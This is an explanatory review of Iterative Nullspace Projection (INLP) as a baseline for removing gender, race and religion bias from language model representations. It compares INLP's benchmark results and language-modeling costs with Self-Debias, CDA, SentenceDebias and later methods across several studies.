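# How INLP performs as a debiasing baseline in independent comparisons

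## What INLP does and how debiasing methods are scored

Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP) is a method for removing chosen information, such as a person's gender, from a neural network's internal representations. A representation is a vector, a list of often several hundred numbers that the network computes for a word, sentence or document and then uses in its place. Networks trained on large collections of text learn the associations in that text, such as between women and nursing, and these can later bias decisions such as which job candidates a program recommends. Debiasing methods try to prevent this by targeting a protected attribute, which is a property such as gender, race or religion that a model's output should not depend on.

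Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced INLP in *Null It Out* (2020) and tested it on word vectors, tweets and short biographies. Other researchers have since used it as a baseline to compare newer methods against, and have applied it to whole language models and to several attributes at once.

### The algorithm

INLP starts with a set of vectors, each with a label such as "man" or "woman". It trains a linear classifier to predict the label. The classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the label from the total. The weights form a vector, w, which points in the direction along which the classifier separates the groups. INLP then removes that direction from the data by projecting every vector onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which the total is zero. It trains a new classifier on the projected data and repeats the process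 until no classifier does better than guessing the most common label.

For an attribute with two values and a w of length 1, the projection is the matrix P = I − wwᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. It multiplies w by the classifier's score for x and subtracts the result from x. If w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the projection subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The new point's score is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Every other point also gets a score of 0 after projection, so this particular classifier can no longer distinguish the attribute's two values.

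The point (0.8, −0.6) is also the nearest point to (2, 1) in the nullspace, so the projection moves the data no further than necessary. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a round changes the distance between two vectors by at most the difference between their scores on w. Two equally "male" vectors have the same score, so they stay exactly as far apart as before.

One round of INLP is rarely enough, because text carries gender in many ways. In *Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP)*, a blog post about the method, Ravfogel and Elazar report results for GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. After INLP removed the first direction it had learned, a linear classifier still predicted gender with 86% accuracy, and accuracy fell to chance only after 35 directions were removed. Removing three hand-picked directions (he − she, John − Mary and father − mother) was less effective, leaving accuracy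 at 98.7%. INLP can also find directions that people would be unlikely to list in advance. On word vectors for the biographies, the first learned direction separated "he" from "she", but a later one had "preschool" and "caregivers" at one end and "Cisco" and "Philips" at the other.

Each round removes one dimension when the attribute has two values. After 300 rounds on the 768-number vectors of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, as few as 468 dimensions may remain. Choosing the number of rounds therefore involves a tradeoff, and Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their own choice was somewhat arbitrary. In one of their tests on tweets, the first 180 rounds narrowed the gap between groups with little loss of accuracy, while further rounds reduced both the gap and accuracy more sharply. Anyone who uses INLP as a baseline must also choose the number of rounds, and the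 resulting score depends partly on that choice.

### Linear guarding and its limit

The state that INLP aims for is linear guarding, in which no linear classifier predicts the attribute better than guessing the most common class. The definition leaves other kinds of classifier out, and the 2020 test on GloVe makes clear how much that matters. Ravfogel and colleagues took the 7,500 most male-associated words, the 7,500 most female-associated and 7,500 neutral ones, and ran 35 rounds. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two genders apart fell from 100% to 49.3%, which is chance. A small nonlinear network with a single hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. (Another nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine with a radial kernel, did no better than chance, so the amount left over depends on the tool that looks for it.)

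The geometry of the words gave a similar result. The correlation between the gender association of a profession's name and the share of its nearest neighbors that had a gender association was 0.852 before INLP and still 0.734 afterwards. However, there was no longer a significant effect on three standard tests of association, such as the one between male names and career words.

INLP's protection holds only when a linear layer makes the final decision. Ravfogel and Elazar leave it to the user to avoid adding nonlinear layers on top of the representations. The protection is also defined over a whole dataset, so gender can be unpredictable across all biographies and still be predictable among the nurses alone.

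### The original result on biographies

Others went on to test the result on occupation classification. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies from 28 occupations. A classifier reads a biography without its opening sentence and predicts the person's occupation. In their invented example, the missing sentence introduces Nancy Lee as a registered nurse, and the rest mentions her degree and her experience in patient support.

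They measure bias with the TPR gap. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of an occupation's members whom the classifier labels correctly, and the gap is the difference in that rate between women and men. If a classifier labeled 90% of female nurses and 80% of male nurses correctly, the gap for nurses would be 0.10. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that deleting names and pronouns reduced the gaps, but significant gaps remained and were correlated with the existing gender imbalance in each occupation.

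Ravfogel and colleagues left the names and pronouns in the biographies and applied INLP to the vectors instead. They trained each round's gender classifier on the biographies of one randomly chosen profession, to remove gender information within professions too, and then retrained only the final linear layer. They squared the 28 gaps, averaged them and took the square root to get a single figure, which gives large gaps extra weight.

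| Representation of the biography | Rounds | Accuracy, before and after | TPR gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100 | 78.2% → 80.1% | 0.203 → 0.124 |
| FastText word vectors | 150 | 78.1% → 73.0% | 0.184 → 0.089 |
| BERT | 300 | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 |

With BERT, INLP roughly halved the gap but lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. The tradeoff can be much worse. In a controlled test on tweets, the researchers varied how closely the writer's dialect, a stand-in for race, tracked the sentiment that the classifier had to predict. With no link between the two, INLP lowered accuracy from 76% to 75% and narrowed the gap only from 0.19 to 0.16. When 80% of the positive tweets were in African American English, INLP narrowed the gap from 0.45 to 0.15 but lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%. Guessing would have given 50%, so the classifier lost half of its advantage over chance.

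Ravfogel and colleagues warned that they did not design INLP to ensure fairness measures such as demographic parity (equal rates of a given decision across groups), although linear guarding may correlate with them. INLP also depends on training data that resemble the data the classifier is later used on, and they made users responsible for checking.

### Why it became a baseline

INLP is easy to adopt. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) provide a minimal implementation and precomputed projection matrices for GloVe and BERT in their public code repository, *nullspace projection*, though they urge people not to treat the resulting vectors as "gender-neutral". INLP is a post hoc method, so it can be applied to a trained model without retraining the whole model. It also isn't specific to gender and works with any property for which there are labeled examples. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy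 (2021) considered similar advantages when choosing the five methods they compared on language models in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*. Their criteria were popularity, ease of implementation and ease of adaptation to biases other than gender.

### Measures of bias in language models

The TPR gap measures behavior in an application. For language models, researchers more often use intrinsic benchmarks, which test the representations or word probabilities directly.

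**SEAT**, the Sentence Encoder Association Test, measures bias in sentence representations. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) puts names and loaded words into sentences with almost no other content. One test compares "This is Katie." and "Jamel is here." with "There is love." and "This is evil." For each name sentence, the test subtracts the average similarity to the unpleasant sentences from the average similarity to the pleasant ones. The effect size is the difference between the two name groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores over all the name sentences. An effect size of 0 means no measured link, and the sign gives the link's direction. May and colleagues stressed that SEAT can detect bias but cannot establish its absence. One reason for caution is that a version of BERT showed a highly significant link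 between gender and math versus art, but none between gender and science versus art, although the two stereotypes are nearly the same.

**StereoSet** (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) scores a model on the probabilities it gives to different continuations of a context. Crowdworkers wrote the contexts, with three continuations each. In one item, "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). The *stereotype score* is the percentage of items on which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype, and the ideal is 50. The *language modeling score* is the percentage on which it ranks a meaningful option above the unrelated one, and the ideal is 100. StereoSet needs both scores because a model that chose at random would get a perfect stereotype score of 50 but be useless as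 a language model. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) still describes the benchmark as foundational.

**CrowS-Pairs** has 1,508 pairs of sentences covering nine types of bias, from race to physical appearance. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the words that identify a group. *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an important discovery "you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", paired with the same sentence using "male". The score is again the percentage of pairs in which the model favors the more stereotyped sentence, with 50 as the ideal. Nangia and colleagues compared the probabilities of the words that the two sentences share, so that a sentence would not score higher merely because it contains a common word like "John". Meade and colleagues scored the differing words instead, so results from the two procedures are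 not directly comparable. The items are short and stand alone, which limits how well they capture bias that depends on context, according to *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025).

### Measures of cost

*Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. A model that gave each actual next word a probability of 1 in 30 would have a perplexity of 30. The usual test text is WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity suits models like OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), which predict text from left to right. BERT predicts hidden words from the context on both sides, so researchers hide one word at a time and compute a pseudo-perplexity, which is not directly comparable with ordinary perplexity.

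*GLUE*, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, is a collection of language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a film review is positive or negative. Researchers fine-tune the model on each task, which means training it further on labeled examples, and then average its scores. A debiased model may relearn some of what it lost during this extra training, so an unchanged GLUE score is weak evidence that debiasing did no damage.

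### The rival methods

Four other methods appear alongside INLP in the main comparison on language models.

- **Counterfactual Data Augmentation (CDA)** rebalances the training text by swapping words, so that a sentence about a doctor and "he" gains a twin with "she", and then trains the model further on the result. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, found that it weakened some of BERT's links between gender and profession with almost no loss of accuracy.
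- **Dropout**, which the same researchers tested, is a standard training technique that switches off random parts of the network. They raised the dropout rate during training, on the hypothesis that the interruptions would keep the model from reinforcing associations between words. Unlike the other methods here, it needs no description of the bias.
- **SentenceDebias** is the closest relative of INLP, since it too subtracts a projection. Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, took natural sentences, swapped words such as "he" and "she", and used principal component analysis, a way of finding the main directions of variation, to pick out the directions to remove. No classifier checks afterwards whether gender is still predictable.
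- **Self-Debias** changes only how the model produces text. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, put a prompt in front of the input that encourages discriminatory text, note which words become more probable, and lower the probability of those words in the real output. The representations stay as they were, so neither SEAT nor GLUE can score this method.

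## The 2022 survey of five debiasing methods on language models

Meade and colleagues posted their survey in 2021 and presented it at a conference in 2022. They believed it was the first large-scale evaluation of several debiasing methods on language models. Much of the earlier work had dealt only with gender bias, and researchers had often paid little attention to how debiasing affected the model's other abilities.

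The survey compared INLP with CDA, Dropout, SentenceDebias and Self-Debias on four models from 2018 and 2019: BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and the smallest version of GPT-2. ALBERT is a lighter relative of BERT that reuses the same weights in every layer, and RoBERTa has BERT's design but was trained for longer on more text. The researchers debiased each model separately for gender, race and religion, then scored the results on SEAT, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. SEAT is a family of tests, so they averaged the effect sizes, ignoring direction, over six tests for gender, seven for race and four for religion. All the text was in English, and they treated gender as binary because the methods did.

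### INLP's settings

The biographies in the 2020 experiments already had gender labels, but ordinary text doesn't, so Meade and colleagues derived labels from the words in each sentence. For gender, they searched part of English Wikipedia for 57 pairs of words, such as "he" and "she" or "king" and "queen", and classed each sentence as male, female or neutral. They sampled 10,000 sentences per class, ran them through the model, and averaged the last layer's vectors across the words in each sentence to get one vector per sentence.

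The survey used 80 rounds of INLP for BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa. A three-class classifier has a set of weights for each class, so each round can remove up to three directions, and 80 rounds can remove up to 240 of BERT's 768. For GPT-2, the researchers ran only 10 rounds because they found larger numbers unstable, so the GPT-2 results are a poor guide to what 80 rounds would have done. The survey refers readers to another INLP-based method for GPT-2, by some of the researchers behind SentenceDebias.

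Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy also used the projection differently from Ravfogel and colleagues, who in 2020 retrained the final layer because the projection might have harmed its performance. The INLP instructions in their released code, Bias Bench, list only one preparatory step, computing the projection matrix. They list no step for retraining the output layer, which turns the last layer's vectors into word probabilities. This fits Drechsel and Herbold's classification of INLP in *GRADIEND* (2025) as a method that adjusts a model's outputs without changing its internal parameters.

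In the language modeling tests, the output layer had been trained on complete vectors but received vectors with many of their original directions removed. This probably explains some of the damage to word prediction, though the survey did not test a retrained output layer. Another mismatch is that the classifiers were trained on sentence averages, while a language model predicts a word from the vector at a single position.

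### Effects on measured bias

The table gives every bias result for INLP, before and after. The ideal is 0 for SEAT and 50 for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs.

| Bias | Model | SEAT effect size | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | BERT | 0.620 → 0.204 | 60.28 → 57.25 | 57.25 → 51.15 |
| | ALBERT | 0.623 → 0.345 | 59.93 → 58.05 | 48.09 → 47.33 |
| | RoBERTa | 0.940 → 0.823 | 66.32 → 60.82 | 60.15 → 55.17 |
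| | GPT-2 | 0.113 → 0.119 | 62.65 → 60.17 | 56.87 → 53.44 |
| Race | BERT | 0.620 → 0.639 | 57.03 → 57.29 | 62.33 → 67.96 |
| | ALBERT | 0.552 → 0.574 | 57.51 → 55.00 | 62.52 → 55.34 |
| | RoBERTa | 0.307 → 0.316 | 61.67 → 58.26 | 63.57 → 61.82 |
| | GPT-2 | 0.448 → 0.447 | 58.90 → 58.96 | 59.69 → 59.69 |
| Religion | BERT | 0.492 → 0.460 | 59.70 → 60.31 | 62.86 → 60.95 |
| | ALBERT | 0.431 → 0.357 | 60.32 → 63.77 | 60.00 → 57.14 |
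| | RoBERTa | 0.127 → 0.246 | 64.28 → 60.34 | 60.00 → 62.86 |
| | GPT-2 | 0.376 → 0.375 | 63.26 → 63.95 | 62.86 → 61.90 |

INLP moved 10 of the 12 gender scores toward the ideal. It did best on BERT, where it beat every other method on all three benchmarks. Four of the six SEAT tests found a statistically significant association in the original BERT, and none did after INLP. One effect size fell from 0.858 to −0.004. But the two effect sizes that started closest to 0 moved further from it, one of them from 0.090 to −0.354. Meade and colleagues suggest that INLP and SentenceDebias did well on SEAT because they try to remove all gender information from the representations, a more aggressive approach than CDA or Dropout.

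The two exceptions for gender are minor. ALBERT's CrowS-Pairs score was already slightly below 50 and fell a little further. GPT-2's SEAT score rose by 0.006, but GPT-2 had shown no significant gender bias on SEAT before debiasing, which Meade and colleagues took as a reason to doubt the test.

INLP's reputation for failing beyond gender comes from its results on race. On BERT, all three scores for race got worse, and the CrowS-Pairs score rose by 5.6 points to 67.96, the worst result of any method. On GPT-2, the scores barely changed, perhaps because INLP ran for only 10 rounds. But the main part of the paper covers only these two models. In the appendix, INLP lowered both the StereoSet and the CrowS-Pairs scores for race on ALBERT and RoBERTa. On RoBERTa, it cut the StereoSet score by 5.5 points for gender, 3.4 for race and 3.9 for religion, the best result of any method in all three categories.

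The word list may be one reason for the weaker results on race. It has 57 pairs for gender but only six sets of three words for race, including "black, white, asian" and "africa, america, china". Many Wikipedia sentences with these words are about colors or geography, so a classifier trained to recognize them may find directions that have little to do with stereotypes about people. INLP can remove only the directions its classifiers find. Meade and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it would not account for why ALBERT and RoBERTa did better with the same list.

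Others have seen the same split between gender and race, at least on BERT. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) applied INLP to BERT and to two BERT-like models trained on far less text. INLP for gender lowered a score that combined StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, but INLP for race did not, and it also reduced accuracy.

The religion results are hard to interpret because the benchmarks often moved in opposite directions on the same model. RoBERTa improved on StereoSet and got worse on SEAT and CrowS-Pairs, while ALBERT did the reverse. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 pairs about religion, so RoBERTa's apparent decline from 60.00 to 62.86 amounts to three pairs. Meade and colleagues repeated StereoSet with several random seeds only for CDA and Dropout, so there is no estimate of how much INLP's scores would vary with a different sample of sentences.

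### Effects on language modeling

A lower stereotype score means little if the model has become worse at language, so Meade and colleagues also measured perplexity on a tenth of WikiText-2, StereoSet's language modeling score, and GLUE. These are the results after debiasing for gender:

| Method | BERT pseudo-perplexity | BERT language modeling score | BERT GLUE | GPT-2 perplexity | GPT-2 language modeling score | GPT-2 GLUE |
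|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.469 | 84.17 | 77.74 | 30.158 | 91.01 | 73.01 |
| INLP | 6.152 | 80.63 | 76.76 | 42.534 | 91.62 | 73.06 |
| SentenceDebias | 4.483 | 84.20 | 77.81 | 65.493 | 87.43 | 72.63 |
| CDA | 4.096 | 83.08 | 77.52 | 35.343 | 90.36 | 74.21 |
| Dropout | 4.202 | 83.04 | 76.28 | 37.370 | 90.40 | 73.16 |
| Self-Debias | 5.494 | 84.09 | n/a | 31.909 | 89.07 | n/a |

On BERT, INLP had the best gender scores on all three bias benchmarks and the worst scores on both language modeling measures. It raised BERT's pseudo-perplexity by 38%. SentenceDebias, which also subtracts a projection, barely worsened BERT's language modeling, but it reduced measured bias less. CDA and Dropout lowered BERT's pseudo-perplexity, perhaps because both involve extra training on Wikipedia, which is also the source of the test text.

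GPT-2's perplexity rose by 41% after only 10 rounds, yet its language modeling score went up slightly. This is an exception, since Meade and colleagues found that higher perplexity generally went with a lower language modeling score. Both can rise together because the language modeling score depends only on which option the model ranks higher, while perplexity depends on the probabilities themselves. In effect, GPT-2 went from giving each actual next word a probability of about 1 in 30 to about 1 in 43, and it could still rank the right words above absurd ones. For generating text, the rise in perplexity probably matters more, since generation draws on the whole distribution of probabilities.

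The loss in language modeling ability also varied between models. INLP for gender lowered the language modeling score by 3.5 points on BERT and 3.2 on ALBERT, but by only 0.7 on RoBERTa, which also had the largest drop in its StereoSet stereotype score. After INLP for race, RoBERTa's language modeling score was practically unchanged (88.93 before, 88.96 after). This makes it hard to explain RoBERTa's lower stereotype scores by damage to the model, although the survey gives perplexities only for BERT and GPT-2. Such damage is a much more plausible explanation for CDA's result on ALBERT, where the StereoSet score for race fell from 57.51 to 53.15 and the language modeling score fell by nearly 11 points.

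### Effects on GLUE

INLP hardly changed the average GLUE scores. They rose from 79.10 to 79.82 on ALBERT, fell from 81.28 to 81.22 on RoBERTa, and barely changed on GPT-2. BERT had the largest loss, about one point, all of it from WNLI, a yes-or-no task about what a pronoun refers to. BERT's accuracy on WNLI fell from 43.66% to 32.86%, but both figures are worse than chance, so the original model had no useful skill at the task to lose. Its average on the other eight tasks rose from 82.00 to 82.24. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports a similarly small change for BERT with INLP, from 79.24 to 79.05.

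Meade and colleagues conjecture that the models relearned what they needed during fine-tuning. If they are right, fine-tuning might restore gender information too, particularly where it helps with the task. They did not measure bias again after fine-tuning, so the GLUE results don't show whether a model that has recovered its abilities is still debiased.

### Was Self-Debias the strongest method?

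Meade and colleagues concluded that Self-Debias was the strongest of the five methods, mainly because it was consistent, and the results support this. In 24 comparisons (four models, three kinds of bias, and two benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs), Self-Debias moved the score toward 50 in 22, and INLP did so in 15. The two exceptions for Self-Debias were both for gender bias on ALBERT, where the StereoSet score rose from 59.93 to 61.52 and the CrowS-Pairs score fell from 48.09 to 45.04. The paper describes the improvement on CrowS-Pairs as consistent across all four models, despite the exception for ALBERT.

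Consistency is not the same as size, however. If one asks which method ended closer to 50, INLP won 13 of the 24 comparisons and Self-Debias 10, with one tie. The result depends heavily on the kind of bias:

| Bias | INLP closer to 50 | Self-Debias closer to 50 | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Religion | 1 | 6 | 1 |

On race, INLP won four comparisons, all on ALBERT and RoBERTa, and Self-Debias won four, all on BERT and GPT-2. Some of the margins are well under a point, so the exact count doesn't mean much. But INLP leads on gender for every model on both benchmarks, which a reader who sees only the overall verdict would not expect.

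Overall, Self-Debias did less damage to language modeling than INLP, though less clearly than the survey suggests by calling its impact minimal. It raised GPT-2's perplexity by 6%, while INLP raised it by 41%. On BERT, it raised pseudo-perplexity by 23%, which is less than INLP's 38% but far more than any of the other three methods. But it lowered GPT-2's language modeling score by 1.9 points, while INLP raised it by 0.6.

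The verdict also leaves out SEAT and GLUE, which can't be used to evaluate Self-Debias. On SEAT, INLP had the lowest gender effect size among the debiased versions of each of the four models. Meade and colleagues acknowledged that Self-Debias could not be used for tasks like those in GLUE and hoped that future versions could. Self-Debias is a reasonable first choice for text generation, especially if race and religion matter as well as gender, but it doesn't help someone who wants to train a classifier on a model's representations, which is the use Ravfogel and colleagues intended for INLP.

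## Later reruns and checks on the benchmarks

Drechsel and Herbold reran INLP to compare it with GRADIEND, their own debiasing method. They used the survey's code on seven models: two sizes of BERT, the smaller DistilBERT, the large version of RoBERTa, GPT-2, and two versions of LLaMA-3.2-3B, which Meta released in 2024, one of them with extra training to follow instructions. They ran INLP for 80 rounds on DistilBERT and the LLaMA models, the same number as for BERT in the survey.

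### The rerun's rankings

Methods often do well on one model or benchmark and badly on another, so Drechsel and Herbold summarized the results of their rerun by *proportional rank*. For each model, they ranked all the versions, including the original, on StereoSet's stereotype score and on SEAT. They converted each rank to a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), then averaged over the models and the two benchmarks. A value of 0.67 means a method did better than about two thirds of its competitors. It doesn't show by how much, and it depends on which competitors are included.

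These are the gender results for the original models and the methods that ran on all seven:

| Method | Proportional rank | Average change in language modeling score |
|---|---|---|
| GRADIEND and INLP together | 0.88 | −0.39 |
| INLP | 0.67 | +0.10 |
| SentenceDebias | 0.60 | −0.52 |
| GRADIEND | 0.46 | −0.73 |
| Self-Debias (StereoSet only) | 0.41 | −9.65 |
| LEACE | 0.36 | −0.49 |
| R-LACE | 0.31 | −2.19 |
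| None | 0.17 | 0 |

INLP was the best single method for gender, and the three combinations that ranked above it all included INLP. GRADIEND can be combined with INLP because the two methods act on different parts of the model. GRADIEND compares the weight changes that would make "he" more likely in a sentence with those that would make "she" more likely, compresses the difference into a single number, and uses that number to edit the weights. INLP can then project the edited model's output vectors.

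LEACE and R-LACE, two successors to INLP, aim to remove an attribute with fewer directions, and the rerun limited R-LACE to one direction. INLP outranked both, which is odd, but the single-projection experiments below suggest a reason.

For race, INLP's rank was 0.46, against 0.44 for the original models. On SEAT the two tied at 0.64, and no method ranked higher. For religion, INLP ranked 0.54 against 0.33. Self-Debias led for both race (0.87) and religion (0.70), though only on StereoSet. The survey's data show the same division, with INLP stronger on gender and Self-Debias on religion.

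The survey's more encouraging race result for RoBERTa did not hold on the larger version. INLP lowered the stereotype score by 3.4 points in 2022 but by only 0.8 in the rerun. For the two BERTs, DistilBERT, and GPT-2, the race score moved by about half a point or less.

### Costs on newer models

INLP's average language modeling score hardly changed in the rerun, whereas the survey had found losses of more than 3 points on BERT and ALBERT. But Drechsel and Herbold did not measure perplexity, which had shown the clearest damage in 2022, so their results don't show whether INLP harms a model's word probabilities.

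They did find a drop on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. INLP for gender lowered the plain LLaMA model's score from 54.46 to 49.57, and the 95% intervals don't overlap. They tested the LLaMA models without fine-tuning, so the models couldn't relearn what the projection removed. The instruction-trained version lost only 0.7 points. LEACE and R-LACE lowered the plain model's score more, by about 11.5 points each.

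The rerun also changes the 2022 finding that Self-Debias had a minimal impact on language modeling. Self-Debias for gender lowered scores by 9.65 points on average, but nearly all of that came from the two LLaMA models, which lost 31 and 33 points. The other five models lost about 0.7 on average. With Self-Debias for race, the LLaMA models lost only 2.3 and 4.0 points. Self-Debias for gender looks like a poor choice for these newer models, at least with the survey's settings.

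### How damage can lower a bias score

A model that chooses at random gets a perfect stereotype score of 50, so a method may appear to reduce bias partly because it damages the model. The language modeling score can be used to estimate this effect roughly. Suppose that debiasing makes a model choose at random on a share *d* of the items and leaves its other choices unchanged. Random choices also give a language modeling score of 50, so both scores move the fraction *d* of the way toward 50. The fall in the language modeling score therefore determines *d*, which can be used to calculate the stereotype score expected from damage alone.

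The table applies this estimate to one gender result from the survey and three from the rerun.

| Model and method | Language modeling score | Stereotype score before | Expected from damage alone | Measured after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with INLP (2022) | 84.17 → 80.63 | 60.28 | 59.2 | 57.25 |
| RoBERTa with INLP | 89.09 → 89.08 | 66.80 | 66.8 | 62.71 |
| GPT-2 with R-LACE | 91.02 → 75.66 | 62.63 | 57.9 | 53.54 |
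| LLaMA-Instruct with Self-Debias | 92.21 → 59.48 | 68.53 | 54.2 | 58.18 |

By this estimate, damage explains about a third of INLP's improvement on BERT in 2022 and none of its improvement on RoBERTa. For Self-Debias on the instruction-trained LLaMA, it would explain more than the whole improvement. These corrections are imprecise because real damage may not be random.

Scores can also be misleading for reasons other than damage to the model. Drechsel and Herbold used GRADIEND to make models more biased toward one gender, as well as to debias them. In their female-biased BERT, the average probability of a female name in a set of test sentences rose from 0.41 to 0.95, and that of a male name fell from 0.54 to 0.03. Yet its stereotype score improved from 61.24 to 58.95, better than the 60.49 of the version they had tried to balance.

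This model's SEAT effect size rose from 0.61 to 0.79, which did indicate a problem. But across the seven models, SEAT ranked the deliberately male-biased versions slightly above the balanced ones (0.44 against 0.42), and StereoSet ranked the female-biased versions slightly above the balanced ones (0.51 against 0.50). The StereoSet result may occur because the score averages over stereotypes about both women and men, so strengthening some and weakening others can bring the overall score closer to 50.

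Ordinary fine-tuning can lower bias scores too. Drechsel and Herbold trained five models on a small set of pronoun puzzles with yes-or-no answers, without using any debiasing method, and measured bias generally fell for all but DistilBERT and GPT-2. After this training, BERT-large and RoBERTa solved 63.46% of the puzzles, the same score a model would get by always giving the more common answer. They had apparently learned nothing useful about pronouns, so it is hard to conclude from their lower bias scores that they had become fairer.

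### How much of a change is noise?

Drechsel and Herbold also estimated error margins, by bootstrapping: they drew 1,000 random samples from each model's test results, with repeats allowed, and recorded how much the score varied. Here are INLP's gender results on four of the models, with 95% intervals:

| Model | Stereotype score | SEAT effect size |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 66.80 ± 1.88 → 62.71 ± 1.94 | 0.58 ± 0.17 → 0.44 ± 0.14 |
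| GPT-2 | 62.63 ± 1.93 → 60.36 ± 1.95 | 0.24 ± 0.29 → 0.23 ± 0.26 |
| LLaMA | 69.44 ± 1.73 → 66.61 ± 1.81 | 0.93 ± 0.16 → 0.70 ± 0.16 |
| LLaMA-Instruct | 68.53 ± 1.80 → 66.13 ± 1.83 | 0.90 ± 0.16 → 0.57 ± 0.19 |

Only RoBERTa's stereotype scores have intervals that don't overlap. GPT-2's margin of 1.93 points is nearly as large as the 2.48-point improvement the survey reported for INLP on that model. On SEAT, GPT-2 again had no clear gender bias to remove. Drechsel and Herbold concluded that the case for existing debiasing methods is less clear than the survey suggested.

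Separate confidence intervals can overlap even when a change is real, because they ignore that the scores before and after debiasing come from the same items. Items on which the model's choice stays the same contribute nothing to the difference, so a better test would count how many choices flipped in each direction. All four stereotype scores in the table also fell, by 2.3 to 4.1 points. These aren't four independent confirmations, since the models were tested on the same items, but I would be surprised if INLP's effect on gender were only noise.

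For small test sets, noise is the more likely explanation. In the survey, INLP lowered BERT's score on the 105 religion pairs in CrowS-Pairs from 62.86 to 60.95, or from 66 pairs to 64. This could mean that only two choices flipped, both toward the ideal, but two random flips would go in the same direction half the time. If more than two flipped and some canceled out, the evidence would be weaker. The 95% margin of error for a single score on 105 pairs is about 9 points.

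Bootstrapping the test results also leaves out the variation from the random sample of sentences on which INLP trains its classifiers, so these intervals understate the true uncertainty.

Researchers also have doubts about what the items measure. Drechsel and Herbold left CrowS-Pairs out of the rerun because they consider it unreliable, pointing to spurious correlations and flawed assumptions about social categories. They cite an audit by Blodgett and colleagues, *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021). The most striking evidence that INLP makes racial bias worse comes from this benchmark, on which BERT's score rose 5.6 points in 2022. On StereoSet, BERT's race score barely moved in either study (57.03 to 57.29 in the survey, 57.04 to 56.97 in the rerun). It is therefore safer to conclude that INLP does little about racial bias in BERT than that it increases it.

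### One projection instead of many

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, asked whether INLP needs so many rounds. Their alternative, Mean Projection, averages the vectors of each group and removes the direction between the two averages, which makes them coincide. INLP's usual classifier finds the widest gap between the groups, which depends mainly on the points near the boundary. Removing that direction can leave the bulk of the two groups apart, so INLP needs another round.

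On the GloVe word vectors from the 2020 experiments, a single Mean Projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to 50.6%, while INLP needed 14 rounds to reach about the same accuracy. A nonlinear classifier recovered gender slightly less often after Mean Projection (81.6%) than after 35 rounds of INLP (85.0%). Mean Projection also disturbed the vectors less, changing 8 of the 120 nearest neighbors of a random set of words, compared with 43 for INLP.

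INLP and Mean Projection performed similarly on the occupation task. With BERT, Mean Projection kept accuracy slightly higher (75.2% against 74.7%), but INLP narrowed the TPR gap more (by 64% against 52%). One weakness of Mean Projection is that a few extreme points can pull a group's average away from most of its members.

INLP still did better on two of three WEAT tests, the word-level form of SEAT:

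| WEAT test | INLP, 1 round | Mean Projection | INLP, 35 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0.008 |
| Math and arts | 0.347 | 0.191 | 0.084 |
| Science and arts | 0.203 | 0.110 | −0.310 |

Two findings suggest that INLP's later rounds do not remove subtler gender bias. Haghighatkhah and colleagues applied Mean Projection and then removed 34 random directions, repeating this 500 times. On average, the result matched INLP's on career and family, was slightly worse on math and arts, and was close to 0 on science and arts, where INLP had overshot. INLP's scores also fell sharply between rounds 20 and 25, well after a linear classifier could no longer detect gender.

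INLP also raised the correlation between the vectors and human judgments of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489, but Mean Projection followed by random projections reached 0.478 on average, and random projections alone reached 0.447. Haghighatkhah and colleagues concluded that INLP's extra effects come from reducing the number of dimensions rather than from removing more gender information.

This could explain why INLP outranked LEACE and R-LACE in the rerun. If losing dimensions lowers SEAT effect sizes as it does WEAT scores, a method that removes many directions has an advantage over one that removes few, even when both remove gender equally well. This remains a guess, because Drechsel and Herbold did not include random projections as a control. Losing dimensions also can't be the full explanation. Random projections alone slightly raised most of the WEAT scores, so removing the gender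 direction first was necessary to lower them. INLP for race also removes many directions, and it left the SEAT scores for race almost unchanged.

### INLP in a 2026 comparison

Papers on new debiasing methods still use INLP as a baseline. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* compares it on BERT with eleven other methods and a new one, HEIMAT, which fine-tunes a model to make similar predictions when only the group mentioned in a prompt changes. INLP's CrowS-Pairs score for gender, 51.15, is the third closest to 50, behind HEIMAT and one other method, but its score for race is the worst of all the methods.

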